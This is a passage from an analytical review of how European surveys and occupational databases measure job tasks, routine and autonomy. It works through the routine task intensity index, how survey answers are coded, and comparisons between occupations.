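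The authors' later data support only part of the complaint. Repetitiveness is negatively correlated with intellectual tasks (−0.79), as they predicted. But standardisation has a slightly positive correlation with intellectual tasks, and Bisello and colleagues conclude that more complex intellectual work is less routine only in the sense of being less repetitive. Many technicians, for example, do demanding work to strict standards. The overlap is therefore a fair objection to a narrow measure of routine, but a weak one to the broad measure the authors adopted.

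### What a machine needs

The economists have a good reply to the claim that routine is a method. In 2003, an engineer needed a complete set of instructions to make a computer take over a task, regardless of why the task was regular or how many times a day someone performed it.

A bank clerk who reads handwritten cheques all day does highly repetitive work, but reading handwriting was one of the economists' examples of a non-routine task. A shopkeeper who works out a tax bill once a year does nothing repetitive, yet the rules are public and a program can apply them. Using repetitiveness to predict what the computers of the time could do would have given the wrong answer in both cases. On this view, automation depends on whether people can codify a task, which is a technical question.

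But tasks also become codifiable over time. Fernández-Macías and Bisello summarise David Autor's account, in which workers typically perfect and codify a task first and machines take it over later, when the technology allows. In *Fewer routine jobs but more routine work*, Bisello and Fernández-Macías connect this sequence to management, arguing that bureaucratic management made office tasks routine before automation, as Taylorism had done in factories. On this view, the two sides describe successive stages of one process.

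Disagreement remains over whether a task's technical nature determines how routine it is, or whether employers can make it more routine. If routine depends only on the task's technical nature, a researcher can score an occupation once and use the score for years. If employers can make work more routine, reorganising it may allow today's machines to do tasks that are currently beyond them. Bisello and Fernández-Macías suggest that new technologies and management principles may now be preparing work for further automation in this way.

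The taxonomy's view of routine as a way of organising work is more convincing, because the history of the factory is hard to explain if routine is a fixed property of tasks. The economists are still right that organising work into a routine is not enough to automate it. A hospital can write a protocol for dressing wounds and still need a nurse to follow it. Organisation also does not reliably predict automation. Sostero notes that researchers commonly treat repetitiveness and standardisation as requirements for automating a task, but that the evidence for this is mixed. Codifiability has also become a weaker guide now that software can learn from examples. Autor and colleagues mentioned one such technique, neural networks, in a 2003 footnote, but said it had played little role so far.

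In practice, the economists did not measure codifiability either. For routine cognitive work, Autor and colleagues used examiners' ratings of how much an occupation requires adaptability to work with "Set limits, Tolerances, or Standards", which is close to what the taxonomy calls standardisation. For routine manual work, they used finger dexterity, which the taxonomy classes as content. Their measure of routine therefore combines a method with a physical task, and neither part measures repetition.

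### One index, two rankings

The definitions matter most when researchers reduce an occupation to a single number. The usual one is the routine task intensity index, which David Autor and David Dorn used in 2013:

RTI = ln(R) − ln(M) − ln(A)

The index is the natural logarithm of R/(M × A), where R, M and A are the occupation's scores for routine, manual and abstract tasks. It is high when the occupation's routine score is large relative to its manual and abstract scores.

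To calculate it from the 2021 database, the physical index can serve for M and the intellectual index for A, which is close to the economists' meaning though not identical. Science and engineering associate professionals, a group that consists largely of technicians, score 0.33 for physical and 0.66 for intellectual tasks. Their score for repetitiveness is 0.26. If repetitiveness alone counts as routine, their index is:

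ln(0.26) − ln(0.33) − ln(0.66) = −1.347 + 1.109 + 0.416 = 0.18

Their standardisation is much higher, at 0.75, and their lack of uncertainty is 0.51. The average of the three components is 0.51, so with the taxonomy's full definition the index becomes:

ln(0.51) − ln(0.33) − ln(0.66) = −0.673 + 1.109 + 0.416 = 0.85

The increase means little by itself, because the average European job also scores higher on the full definition (0.50) than on repetitiveness alone (0.36). The important comparison is between technicians and other workers. The table gives the same calculation for three more occupations.

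| Occupation | Physical | Intellectual | Repetitiveness | All three components | RTI, repetitiveness only | RTI, all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science and engineering associate professionals | 0.33 | 0.66 | 0.26 | 0.51 | 0.18 | 0.85 |
| Protective services workers | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.65 |
| Building workers, except electricians | 0.62 | 0.37 | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.91 | 1.01 |
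| Chief executives, senior officials and legislators | 0.15 | 0.79 | 0.12 | 0.37 | 0.01 | 1.14 |

Technicians are less routine-intensive than protective services workers, such as police officers and guards, when routine is measured by repetitiveness alone, but more routine-intensive under the full definition. Chief executives also move from the bottom of the table to the top under the full definition, above building workers, which is absurd if the index is supposed to show whose work a computer could do.

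The chief executives' result comes from the formula as much as from the definition of routine. They do very little physical work, and subtracting ln(0.15) adds 1.90 to their index. Their repetitiveness score is low enough to cancel this out, but their score on the full definition is not. Averaging the three components produces a routine score that varies little between jobs, with a standard deviation of 0.10, compared with 0.15 to 0.17 for each component. The index therefore mostly reflects how much physical and intellectual work people do.

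Repetitiveness gives a sensible order for these four occupations, but that is not enough to show it is the right measure. It ignores the strict standards that technicians work to, which might be what makes some of their tasks easy to hand over to software. The calculation does show that the taxonomy's routine score is a poor substitute for R in this formula. Bisello and colleagues attribute the score's low variability to the different ways in which standardisation and repetitiveness behave across occupations, and do not regard it as a weakness. This difference is a good reason to use the components separately.

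### Where the components part company

Bisello and colleagues observe that repetitive work is usually standardised, such as that of stationary plant and machine operators, who score 0.63 for repetitiveness and 0.79 for standardisation. Standardised work, however, is often not repetitive, most clearly among technicians. Some jobs are also repetitive without being especially standardised. Cleaners score 0.51 for repetitiveness, well above the average, but only 0.45 for standardisation, below the average of 0.59. They repeat the same movements every day, but few work to numerical targets or precise quality standards.

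Computer use helps to explain the split between repetitive and standardised work. Repetitive jobs involve little computer use, while standardised jobs involve about as much as other jobs. Clerks who keep numerical records, for instance, combine computer work and intellectual tasks with set procedures. Counting jobs as routine based on repetitiveness would therefore miss many people who work at a screen under detailed rules.

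The three components also do not form a single cluster statistically. When Bisello and colleagues looked for the factors underlying all their indices, standardisation dominated one factor and lack of uncertainty dominated another. Repetitiveness was spread across several factors, and its strongest link was a negative one with a factor made up mainly of autonomy and creativity. This fits the definition of Matthes and colleagues rather well, since it suggests that repetitive work is largely work that leaves people little room to decide or invent.

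In the 2022 EU survey of job skills, which Sostero analysed, two components of routine vary in opposite directions with firm size. The survey asked more than 440,000 people separately how repetitive their work was and how far strict procedures described it. The share of employees who said that strict procedures described their work to a very large extent rose from 13.8 per cent in firms with fewer than ten people to 21.4 per cent in firms with 250 or more. The corresponding share for repetitiveness fell from 21.8 to 17.2 per cent.

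Sostero had expected large organisations to introduce more explicit procedures, and thought this might also make work more repetitive. Work in large firms was more standardised, but it was less repetitive. The figures are not adjusted for industry. About 23 per cent of employees in the largest firms work in manufacturing, compared with 7 per cent in the smallest, which may account for some of the extra standardisation. But factory jobs also tend to be repetitive, so the industry mix should have made work in large firms more repetitive, not less. Work there may be less repetitive because large firms employ more people in specialised office work, such as law and finance, who follow many rules but seldom repeat a task.

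Sostero's routine index is the average of the two answers, without a measure of uncertainty. It shows no clear pattern by firm size because the opposite trends cancel out, and it varies surprisingly little between occupations. Sostero suggests that workers may judge repetitiveness and standardisation subjectively, or that the organisation of work may differ more between firms than between jobs. The second explanation would follow from the taxonomy, but a survey of individual workers that does not identify their firms cannot distinguish it from the first.

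## How are tasks measured and turned into scores?

The task scores quoted so far come from answers given by workers about their own jobs or by experts about an occupation. Bisello and colleagues combined both kinds of source in their 2021 database. In 2022 Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, added questions based on the taxonomy to a much larger survey. In both cases researchers made many small decisions when turning answers into scores, and some of these affect which jobs look more physical or more routine.

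### Databases that describe occupations

Autor, Levy and Murnane took their ratings from the Dictionary of Occupational Titles (DOT), whose trained analysts based them on observations and interviews at selected workplaces. Since 1998, the US Department of Labor has run the DOT's successor, an online database called O*NET. Sostero describes two layers of information in it. The first rates every occupation on the same 41 general activities, such as working directly with the public. The second contains nearly 20,000 statements about particular occupations, for instance that dental assistants apply fluoride to teeth. Surveys of workers supply part of the information, analysts rate abilities and skills, and experts describe occupations too small to survey.

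Italy has the only close European copy of O*NET, the *Indagine Campionaria sulle Professioni* (ICP, "sample survey of occupations"). Cetrulo and colleagues used it to study power at work. The research institute INAPP and the statistics office ISTAT run the survey. For the 2012 round, they drew a separate sample for each occupation. They used employment data to find the sectors where an occupation was common, then picked firms in those sectors at random from the national business register. They interviewed an average of about 20 workers per occupation, and experts then checked the results.

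These databases cover all occupations in great detail. Their main limit is that they give each occupation a single set of scores, which hides differences between workers and between sectors. Their designers also aimed to describe occupations in detail at one moment rather than track change, and each database covers one country.

Not all expert databases contain measurements. ESCO, the European Commission's dictionary of occupations and skills, lists nearly 14,000 skills and more than 3,000 occupations. It has no survey of jobholders, so a researcher can look up which skills an occupation requires but not how much people in it use each one.

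### Surveys in which workers describe their jobs

Eurofound has run the European Working Conditions Survey (EWCS) since 1990, normally every five years. In 2015 its interviewers spoke face to face with nearly 44,000 employees and self-employed people in 35 countries. The survey is strongest on how work is organised, with questions on whether people can change the order of their tasks or take a break when they wish.

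PIAAC, the OECD's adult skills survey, is strongest on intellectual tasks. It tests adults in literacy, numeracy and problem solving, and also asks how often they read manuals, calculate budgets or write reports at work. Only the questions about work help to measure tasks, because a test score describes the person rather than the job.

Because surveys record individual workers, researchers can see how much work varies among people in the same job and relate it to their pay, education or contract. But people may describe their work inaccurately. In *What do Europeans do at work?*, the Eurofound report that introduced the taxonomy, Fernández-Macías, Hurley and Bisello (2016) point out that dissatisfied workers may exaggerate how routine their jobs are and that new recruits may not know the answers. If an interviewer records a worker's occupation incorrectly, the worker's answers also distort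 the score of a job they do not do.

Workers may also not distinguish between ideas that researchers treat as separate. The ICP asks separately how important an activity is and how often the worker does it, but Sostero found that the two sets of answers correlate at more than 0.95.

It is hard to run a detailed survey on a large sample. To overcome the limits of O*NET, the American sociologist Michael Handel designed STAMP, a survey with about 166 questions on job characteristics. It covered 2,304 people, which Bisello and colleagues consider too few to describe detailed occupations.

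### From questions to a database

No single source covers the whole taxonomy, so Bisello and colleagues combined ICP 2012, EWCS 2015 and the first cycle of PIAAC. Their procedure largely follows the one used for the 2016 database.

1. Find the questions in each source that could match an entry in the taxonomy.
2. Check that the questions for an entry go together, and drop those that do not fit.
3. Convert the answers to a scale from 0 to 1.
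4. Average the questions within each entry, then average the entries up the tree.
5. Average the results by job, meaning a two-digit occupation in a two-digit sector. ICP scores are by occupation only, because the survey has no breakdown by sector.
6. Check that the sources agree and average them.
7. Add the number of people in each job in 2019, so that large jobs count for more in European averages.

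The first step determines how much each source contributes. The table shows where the data for the 30 lowest-level entries come from.

| Source of data | Entries |
|---|---|
| ICP only | Navigation, sights and sounds, search and retrieval, planning, serving, caring, control |
| EWCS only | Standardisation, uncertainty |
| PIAAC only | Basic ICT |
| Two or three sources | Strength, dexterity, the three kinds of literacy, both kinds of numeracy, conceptualisation, creativity, teaching, selling, managing, latitude, teamwork, repetitiveness, non-digital machinery, advanced ICT |
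| None | Robots, specialised ICT, other digital machines |

Bisello and colleagues name specialised ICT as the only entry they could not measure, but their published scores also omit robots and other digital machines. This is an awkward gap in a taxonomy meant for assessing new technologies. Researchers can use the database to describe the jobs that robots might change, but not to identify who works with robots.

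Matching questions to entries also involves judgement. The database measures uncertainty using only the question about interruptions, although the EWCS also has a question on whether people solve unforeseen problems on their own. Bisello and colleagues used that second question for creativity. They measured both planning and managing with an ICP question about scheduling events and other people's work, which must account for some of the very high correlation between the two (0.88). Control is supposed to cover the monitoring of work, but its three questions are about working without much supervision. The software that logs every step on the invented nurse's ward might therefore not affect the control score.

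Many ICP questions are about abilities, such as adding and subtracting quickly or judging distances. Under the taxonomy, these are skills, not tasks. Using skills in place of tasks is reasonable if each skill matches one task, as Rodrigues and colleagues argue, but it weakens the claim that the database records what people do.

### Averaging up the tree

The scores for technicians (science and engineering associate professionals) show how the averaging works. The published scores are rounded, so the last digit does not always match.

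| Index | Components | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Literacy | Business 0.58, technical 0.66, humanities 0.58 | 0.61 |
| Numeracy | Accounting 0.52, analytic 0.59 | 0.55 |
| Codified information | Literacy 0.61, numeracy 0.55 | 0.58 |
| Gathering and evaluating information | Search 0.80, conceptualisation 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Creativity and resolution | Creativity 0.71, planning 0.69 | 0.70 |
| Problem solving | Gathering 0.76, resolution 0.70 | 0.73 |
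| Intellectual tasks | Codified information 0.58, problem solving 0.73 | 0.66 |

Entries on the same branch count equally, so an entry's weight in the total depends on how the taxonomy is divided. Accounting makes up an eighth of the intellectual index and technical literacy a twelfth, because numeracy has two parts and literacy has three. Equal weights are easy to understand and check, but they do not reflect any evidence that one task matters more than another.

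The technicians' scores also contain what looks like an error. Business and humanities literacy have identical scores in every occupation, although one is based on questions about letters and invoices and the other on questions about articles and books. In the 2016 database, chief executives scored 0.88 for business literacy and 0.50 for humanities literacy, but in 2021 they scored 0.94 for both. The effect on the totals is small, because a humanities score that is 0.4 too high adds only about 0.03 to the intellectual index. However, the humanities score seems too unreliable to use by itself.

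Another weakness of the job averages is that some are based on very few people. Crossing 43 occupations with 88 sectors gives 3,784 possible jobs. Spread evenly, the whole EWCS sample would provide fewer than 12 people per job, and the database uses only part of that sample. The problem mainly affects small jobs, because many combinations do not exist in practice and most people work in the larger jobs. Bisello and colleagues calculated the number of respondents per job for both surveys, which helps to identify the affected jobs.

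### Do the questions belong together?

Bisello and colleagues tested their choices in three ways. Correlations show whether jobs that score high on one question also score high on another. Factor analysis looks for a few underlying dimensions that could explain the pattern of answers. Cronbach's alpha summarises how consistently a group of indicators behaves. In its simplest form,

α = k·r / (1 + (k − 1)·r)

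where k is the number of indicators and r is the average correlation between them. Alpha is 1 if the indicators agree perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated on average. It also rises with the number of indicators. With an average correlation of 0.5, three indicators give an alpha of 0.75 and twenty give 0.95.

| Part of the taxonomy | Alpha, 2016 | Alpha, 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Physical tasks | 0.80 | 0.77 |
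| Intellectual tasks | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| Social tasks | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| Methods | 0.43 | 0.71 |
| Tools | 0.82 | 0.86 |

Researchers often treat 0.7 as the minimum for a usable index. All five parts reach it in 2021, though methods only just does. The authors expected methods to score lowest because autonomy, teamwork and routine are different features of work organisation, and a job with a lot of one need not have a lot of the others. Fernández-Macías and colleagues gave the same explanation for the much lower figure in 2016 and did not calculate a total score for methods. The 2021 database has no total score for methods either. The figure may have risen since 2016 simply because there are more indicators.

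A high alpha can also mislead, because indicators can be closely related without measuring the same thing. Tools have an alpha of 0.86 mainly because people who use a lot of non-digital machinery tend to use computers less. The intellectual indicators have an alpha of 0.96, but the factor analysis found five separate factors among them, and these tended to group indicators by source. Most of the ICP indicators formed one factor, while those from PIAAC made up two others. Some of the agreement within the intellectual index therefore comes from asking the same people similar questions.

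Agreement between sources is better evidence, and the sources mostly agree. The ICP and the EWCS agree fairly well on which jobs need strength (a correlation of about 0.7), and the ICP and PIAAC agree on which involve teaching (0.8). The ICP and PIAAC agree much less on technical literacy (0.53). The ICP measures it with one item on providing instructions, drawings or specifications for making and maintaining equipment, while PIAAC asks how often people read manuals or diagrams, write reports and fill in forms. An administrator who fills in forms all day would score high in PIAAC and low in the ICP.

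### What do 0 and 1 mean?

Fernández-Macías and colleagues point out that one activity can count under several headings. For example, a teacher giving a lesson is also processing information and solving problems. The scores for a job can therefore add up to far more than 1, and a score of 0.5 does not mean that workers spend half their time on a task.

The ends of the scale also mean different things in different parts of the database. In all seven entries that rely on the ICP alone, the highest-scoring occupation scores 1.00 and the lowest scores 0.00. For example, sales workers score 1.00 for serving, while assemblers score 0.00. Standardisation, which comes from the EWCS, ranges only from 0.23 to 0.85. This suggests that Bisello and colleagues stretched the ICP scores to fill the scale. If so, the 0.00 means that assemblers deal with customers less than other occupations do, not that they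 never do.

Stretching preserves the order of occupations on a single entry, so researchers can still compare them on that entry. However, it makes comparisons between entries unreliable. The average European job scores 0.50 for serving and 0.31 for managing, but part of that difference may come from the scales.

Bisello and colleagues note that scores vary more between jobs in the new database than in the old one and take this as a sign of better data. Sales workers scored only 0.61 for serving in 2016. A stretched scale would produce the same increase even if the data were no better.

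### Italian workers standing in for Europeans

The two versions differ most in their occupational database. The 2016 version uses O*NET because there was no suitable European source.

| | 2016 database | 2021 database |
|---|---|---|
| Occupational database | O*NET (United States) | ICP 2012 (Italy) |
| Working conditions survey | EWCS 2010 | EWCS 2015 |
| Adult skills survey | PIAAC, including the United States | PIAAC, 12 EU countries |
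| Countries in the EWCS data | The 15 EU members before 2004 | The same without the United Kingdom |
| Employment figures | 2012 | 2019 |

Replacing American data with Italian data brings the scores closer to Europe but still lets one country represent many. The ICP contributes to all 18 entries for task content and is the only source for six. Bisello and colleagues acknowledge that relying on one country may hide national differences, but argue that larger samples and combining several questions and sources reduce the risk of bias. Combining sources cannot help the entries that rely on the ICP alone. The content of an occupation varies less between countries than its methods do, which is some reassurance about the content scores but not about control, a method that is also measured only with the ICP.

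Jimenez Martinez and colleagues provide a partial test. They found that their four groups of tasks were remarkably stable across countries, but that the amount of each task people do differed substantially. Italian data may therefore be a fair guide to which tasks go together in other countries, but they are a worse guide to how much of each task people do there.

Even the entries based on many countries give one set of scores for the whole region, which excludes countries that joined the EU in 2004 or later. Bisello and colleagues recommend also using a less detailed companion database built from national sources in five EU countries.

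### The 2022 EU module

In their 2021 paper, Bisello and colleagues called for a dedicated European survey of tasks. The closest so far is the 2022 "job skills" module that Sostero analysed, part of the EU Labour Force Survey, which is used to produce official employment figures. Despite its name, the module covers what people do rather than how well they can do it. It had more than 440,000 respondents aged 15 to 74 across all 27 member states, who were in work or had left a job in the previous two years.

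Sostero grouped its 11 questions into six indices.

| Index | Questions | Type of answer |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Hard physical work; finger dexterity | Share of working time |
| Cognitive | Reading manuals and technical documents; relatively complex calculations | Share of working time |
| Communication | Advising, training or teaching; contact with people inside the organisation; contact with people outside it | Share of working time |
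| Digital tools | Working on digital devices | Share of working time |
| Autonomy | Freedom over the order and content of tasks | Large, some, or little to none |
| Routine | Repetitiveness; strict procedures | Extent, from very large to none |

The module's main advantage over the 2021 database is that each person answered questions on content, methods and tools, so researchers do not have to combine three surveys. The sample is also large enough to compare the same occupation across countries. However, the module does not cover caring, selling, managing, problem solving, teamwork, uncertainty or non-digital machinery.

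Some of the questions are also narrower than the names of the indices suggest. A manager who reads emails all day could truthfully report doing no reading, because the question is about manuals and technical documents. Nearly 56 per cent of respondents said they spent no time on tasks involving finger dexterity, but only about 29 per cent said they never used digital devices. Even allowing for missing answers, at least a fifth of the sample must use a digital device at work but report no finger dexterity. Many people evidently do not count typing, whereas Rodrigues and colleagues treat it as a use of dexterity.

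Two of the indices combine answers that are only weakly correlated. The correlation is 0.28 between strength and finger dexterity, and 0.29 between repetitiveness and strict procedures. By the formula above, this gives alphas of about 0.44 and 0.45, well below those of the 2021 database, in which strength and dexterity correlate at 0.81. The wording of the questions explains part of the gap, as the ICP's dexterity questions also cover limb coordination and balance. Another reason is that the database compares averages for whole jobs, which hide differences between individuals, so its high consistency does not necessarily apply to individual workers.

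### Scoring one nurse's answers

Sostero converts survey answers into numbers to calculate the indices. A task scores 1 if a person spends all or most of their time on it, 0.5 for half or slightly more, 0.25 for some, 0.1 for little and 0 for none. Answers on repetitiveness and strict procedures use the same five values, from 1 for "to a very large extent" to 0 for "to no extent". Autonomy over order and autonomy over content are each scored 1 for "large", 0.5 for "some" and 0 for "little or none", and Sostero uses the lower of the two scores.

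The nurse in this example is also invented. The last column shows an alternative in which the five codes are evenly spaced, at 1, 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.

| Question | Answer | Eurofound code | Even code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard physical work | Some of the time | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Finger dexterity | Half the time | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Reading | Little of the time | 0.1 | 0.25 |
| Calculating | Little of the time | 0.1 | 0.25 |
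| Advising and training | Some of the time | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Contact inside the organisation | All or most of the time | 1 | 1 |
| Contact outside it | Half the time | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Digital devices | Some of the time | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Autonomy | Some over order, little over content | 0 | 0 |
| Repetitiveness | To some extent | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Strict procedures | To a large extent | 0.5 | 0.75 |

Each index is the average of its questions. The manual index, for example, is (0.25 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.375.

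| Index | Eurofound codes | Even codes |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | 0.375 | 0.625 |
| Cognitive | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Communication | 0.58 | 0.75 |
| Digital tools | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Autonomy | 0 | 0 |
| Routine | 0.375 | 0.625 |

The choice of codes can change which of two workers scores higher on the manual index. A building labourer who does hard physical work all the time and reports no finger dexterity scores 0.5 with either set of codes. The nurse therefore scores lower than the labourer with Eurofound's codes but higher with evenly spaced codes.

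The codes also affect averages for the whole sample. Calculated from the published shares of answers, excluding people who did not respond, the average routine index is 0.41 with Eurofound's codes and 0.56 with even codes. The autonomy index is 0.42 in both cases because its codes are already evenly spaced. The average European job therefore has about as much routine as autonomy with Eurofound's codes, but clearly more routine with even codes. Sostero argues that the numerical codes allow meaningful comparisons between averages, whatever the type of question, but this holds better for comparing groups of workers on one index than for comparing indices.

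Eurofound's codes make sense for questions about time, since someone who spends half the day on a task should score about 0.5. They are harder to justify for questions about repetitiveness and strict procedures, because nothing suggests that "a large extent" is half as much as "a very large extent".

Taking the lower of the two autonomy scores is stricter than averaging them. The nurse has some say over the order of tasks but scores 0, the same as a colleague with no say over anything. About 15 per cent of the sample are in a similar position, with at least some freedom over either order or content but little or none over the other. Averaging the two scores would give the nurse 0.25 and raise the European average from 0.42 to about 0.50.

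### Missing answers and ageing data

Between 7 and 10 per cent of answers are missing, depending on the question, and Sostero's published averages appear to count them as zeros. For digital devices, 25.3 per cent of the sample answered "all or most", 12.5 per cent "half", 11.8 per cent "some" and 15.0 per cent "little". The sum of these shares multiplied by their codes is 0.36, which is the published EU average. Excluding the missing answers would raise it to 0.39. The published average for autonomy, 0.377, also matches a calculation that counts missing answers as zeros.

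The effect on EU averages is modest but could be larger for individual countries. In Germany, only 28,219 of the 62,603 people in the module's sample responded, by far the lowest rate in the EU. If the country figures are treated the same way, Germany's scores are too low, and comparisons with its neighbours need care.

Eurostat has run the module only once, so it cannot show whether work is changing. Comparing the 2021 database with the 2016 version does not show this either, because the sources and some of the entries changed in between.

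All three sources of the 2021 database now have newer rounds. INAPP repeated the ICP in 2023, Eurofound ran the EWCS again in 2024, and the OECD published the first results of PIAAC's second cycle that year. No one appears to have used them to update the database. Cedefop, the EU agency for vocational training, still lists ICP 2012, EWCS 2015 and PIAAC as the sources on its page for the dataset. Anyone using the scores in 2026 is therefore combining 2019 employment figures with survey answers from about 2011 to 2015, years before generative AI came into everyday use at work.

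## What do the scores show about European jobs?

The 2021 database shows what the average job is like in 14 western European countries, the EU-15 without the United Kingdom. Bisello and colleagues weighted each job by its employment in 2019, so the region's 10.5 million sales workers count about 1.7 times as much as its 6.2 million cleaners and helpers. The table also gives the averages that Fernández-Macías and colleagues calculated from the 2016 database for the whole EU-15, using employment in 2014. The standard deviation measures how far jobs' scores typically are from the average.

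| Index | Average, 2021 database | Standard deviation, 2021 | Average, 2016 database |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical tasks | 0.34 | 0.17 | 0.28 |
| Intellectual tasks | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.49 |
| Social tasks | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.40 |
| Autonomy | 0.53 | 0.19 | 0.58 |
| Teamwork | 0.57 | 0.14 | 0.48 |
| Routine | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.49 |
| Basic ICT | 0.59 | 0.23 | 0.59 |
| Advanced ICT | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.08 |

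In both databases, intellectual tasks have the highest average of the three kinds of content and physical tasks the lowest. Workers use ordinary office software a good deal but seldom program or administer computer systems. Four of the averages barely differ between the databases, although one database relied on American occupational data and the other on Italian. The averages for teamwork and physical tasks differ more, but this may be due to the change of sources.

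No real job has exactly this profile. The averages are useful mainly as a benchmark, because a score of 0.44 for autonomy is hard to interpret without knowing that the average is 0.53. They also hide how widely jobs differ. Finding information and grasping new ideas have similar averages (0.58 and 0.62), but jobs vary much more on finding information. General office clerks score 1.00 for finding information and cleaners score 0.03, while cleaners score 0.25 for grasping new ideas.

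The averages also depend heavily on the questions used to calculate them. In the 2022 module of the EU Labour Force Survey, cognitive tasks have the lowest average of the six indices (0.14), while in the database intellectual tasks have one of the higher averages. Neither average measures how much Europeans think at work. The module's index covers only reading manuals and technical documents and doing complex calculations. The database also counts problem solving, which most jobs involve (0.57).

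### Four large jobs compared

The four jobs that employ the most people in the region are sales workers in shops, teachers in education, personal service workers in restaurants and bars, and health professionals in health care. Bisello and colleagues present the scores for these jobs as charts, so the table below uses their published figures for the same occupations in all sectors. This means that personal service workers include hairdressers as well as waiters.

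| Index | Sales workers | Personal service workers | Teachers | Health professionals | Average job |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical tasks | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.29 | 0.37 | 0.34 |
| Intellectual tasks | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| Social tasks | 0.41 | 0.46 | 0.59 | 0.67 | 0.40 |
| – Serving | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.40 | 0.81 | 0.50 |
| – Teaching | 0.16 | 0.28 | 0.88 | 0.53 | 0.35 |
| – Caring | 0.21 | 0.44 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.39 |
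| Autonomy | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.53 |
| Teamwork | 0.49 | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.57 |
| Routine | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Basic ICT | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.59 |

Whether two jobs look alike depends on the index. Teachers and health professionals have almost the same score for intellectual tasks, but on physical tasks teachers are closest to sales workers. All three score above average on social tasks. Sales workers do so almost entirely because they serve customers, while health professionals score above average on every kind of social task.

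Routine scores differ little across the four jobs, because teachers and health professionals combine low repetitiveness with fairly high standardisation. Bisello and colleagues write that routine is above 0.6 in all four, but the scores in their table are between 0.46 and 0.54.

Each column also averages over people who do quite different work. Health professionals include doctors and nurses, and Fernández-Macías and colleagues found that doctors do more reading, calculating, managing and teaching than nurses. In the 2022 module, Sostero found that 24 per cent of medical doctors had a high degree of autonomy over both the order and the content of their tasks, compared with 15 per cent of nursing and midwifery professionals.

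### Which tasks go together

Bisello and colleagues calculated correlations between the indices to study how jobs combine tasks. Jobs with more physical tasks tend to have fewer intellectual tasks (−0.64) and fewer social tasks (−0.52), while social and intellectual tasks tend to occur together (0.66). Squaring the first correlation shows that the physical index accounts for about 41 per cent of the variation in the intellectual index, so some jobs don't fit the pattern. Electrical and electronic trades workers, for example, score above average on both (0.50 for physical and 0.55 for intellectual tasks). One reason is that skilled manual workers often have to read manuals and drawings, so technical literacy has only a weak negative correlation with physical tasks (−0.33).

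The figure of 0.66 for social and intellectual tasks is an even rougher summary, because the five kinds of social task behave very differently.

| Social task | Correlation with physical tasks | With intellectual tasks | With autonomy | With computing devices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Managing | −0.46 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.60 |
| Selling and influencing | −0.61 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| Teaching | −0.41 | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.54 |
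| Serving | −0.35 | 0.22 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Caring | −0.15 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.14 |

Managing, selling and teaching tend to occur in the same jobs as intellectual work, autonomy and computer use. Serving is only loosely linked to this group, and caring hardly at all. Bisello and colleagues call caring a stand-alone task that workers do not often combine with others.

Carers do plenty of other tasks, but those tasks differ so much from one caring job to another that a job's caring score is a poor guide to its other scores. Health professionals score 1.00 for caring and above average on physical, intellectual and social tasks. Personal care workers score 0.90 for caring and 0.29 for intellectual tasks, while cleaners score 0.54 for caring and 0.10 for intellectual tasks.

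These correlations compare averages for whole jobs. Among individual workers the links look weaker. In the 2022 module, time spent on hard physical work correlates at −0.20 with time spent reading and −0.14 with time spent calculating. The difference comes partly from the module's narrower questions and partly from averaging, so the bundles describe typical jobs better than they describe individual workers.

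### Why one task type is not enough

A researcher who measures only one type of task may attribute the effects of other types to it. Sostero divided the module's respondents into ten equal groups by their position in their own country's income distribution, and found that cognitive tasks, communication, use of digital devices and autonomy all increase steadily with income. A researcher who measured only cognitive tasks would find that they go with higher pay, but could not tell whether employers were paying for reading and calculating or for something that comes with them.

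Sostero suggests two explanations, both of which fit the data. Cognitive skills may be scarce, which raises the pay of people who have them and gives them more power to bargain over working conditions. Employers may also combine tasks into jobs according to status, so that people in senior positions get both interesting work and the freedom to organise it.

Manual work peaks in the third income group from the bottom and routine work in the fourth. Sostero attributes these peaks largely to low- to middle-paid manufacturing jobs, and notes that the lowest-paid jobs are typically in services and involve less manual and routine work.

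Bundling also affects what happens when a machine takes over a task. Fernández-Macías and colleagues give the example of computers that can process information in place of people. If the same workers also deal with customers or colleagues, employers may still need them in the short and medium term. The effect on employment would come later, as training and occupations change and the tasks separate. It may be much more immediate if a task is tied to a few occupations and seldom combined with other tasks.

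They think researchers should study individual tasks as well as bundles. A statistical analysis of the 2016 database reduced its 20 lowest-level indices to four underlying factors that retained about three-quarters of the variation, but they kept the detailed indices. A new technology usually affects particular tasks, so someone studying it needs to see those tasks separately before asking what they are bundled with.

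### Does content follow the occupation?

Bisello and colleagues argue that the content of work depends mainly on the occupation, while methods depend more on the country, sector and kind of establishment.

Scores differ widely between occupations. In the 2022 module, the index for digital devices is 0.02 for cleaners and 0.92 for software developers, and the manual index is 0.03 for mathematicians and 0.49 for building finishers. Routine varies less, from 0.22 for managers of computer services to 0.57 for train drivers. Autonomy, which the taxonomy classes as a method, also differs a lot by occupation. About 53 per cent of managers and 48 per cent of skilled agricultural workers say they have high autonomy over the content of their tasks, compared with 13 per cent of plant and machine operators.

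Fernández-Macías and colleagues tested the argument on individual answers from the 2010 European Working Conditions Survey and PIAAC. They divided the variation in each index into differences between jobs and differences between workers in the same job. Jobs would explain all of the variation if everyone in the same job gave the same answer, and none of it if every job had the same average. The researchers then did the same for countries.

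| Index | Variation explained by job | Variation explained by country |
|---|---|---|
| Business literacy | 40.7% | 2.6% |
| Strength | 33.8% | 4.0% |
| Teaching | 29.9% | 5.8% |
| Dexterity | 11.2% | 6.9% |
| Autonomy | 20.9% | 3.5% |
| Repetitiveness | 14.6% | 4.4% |
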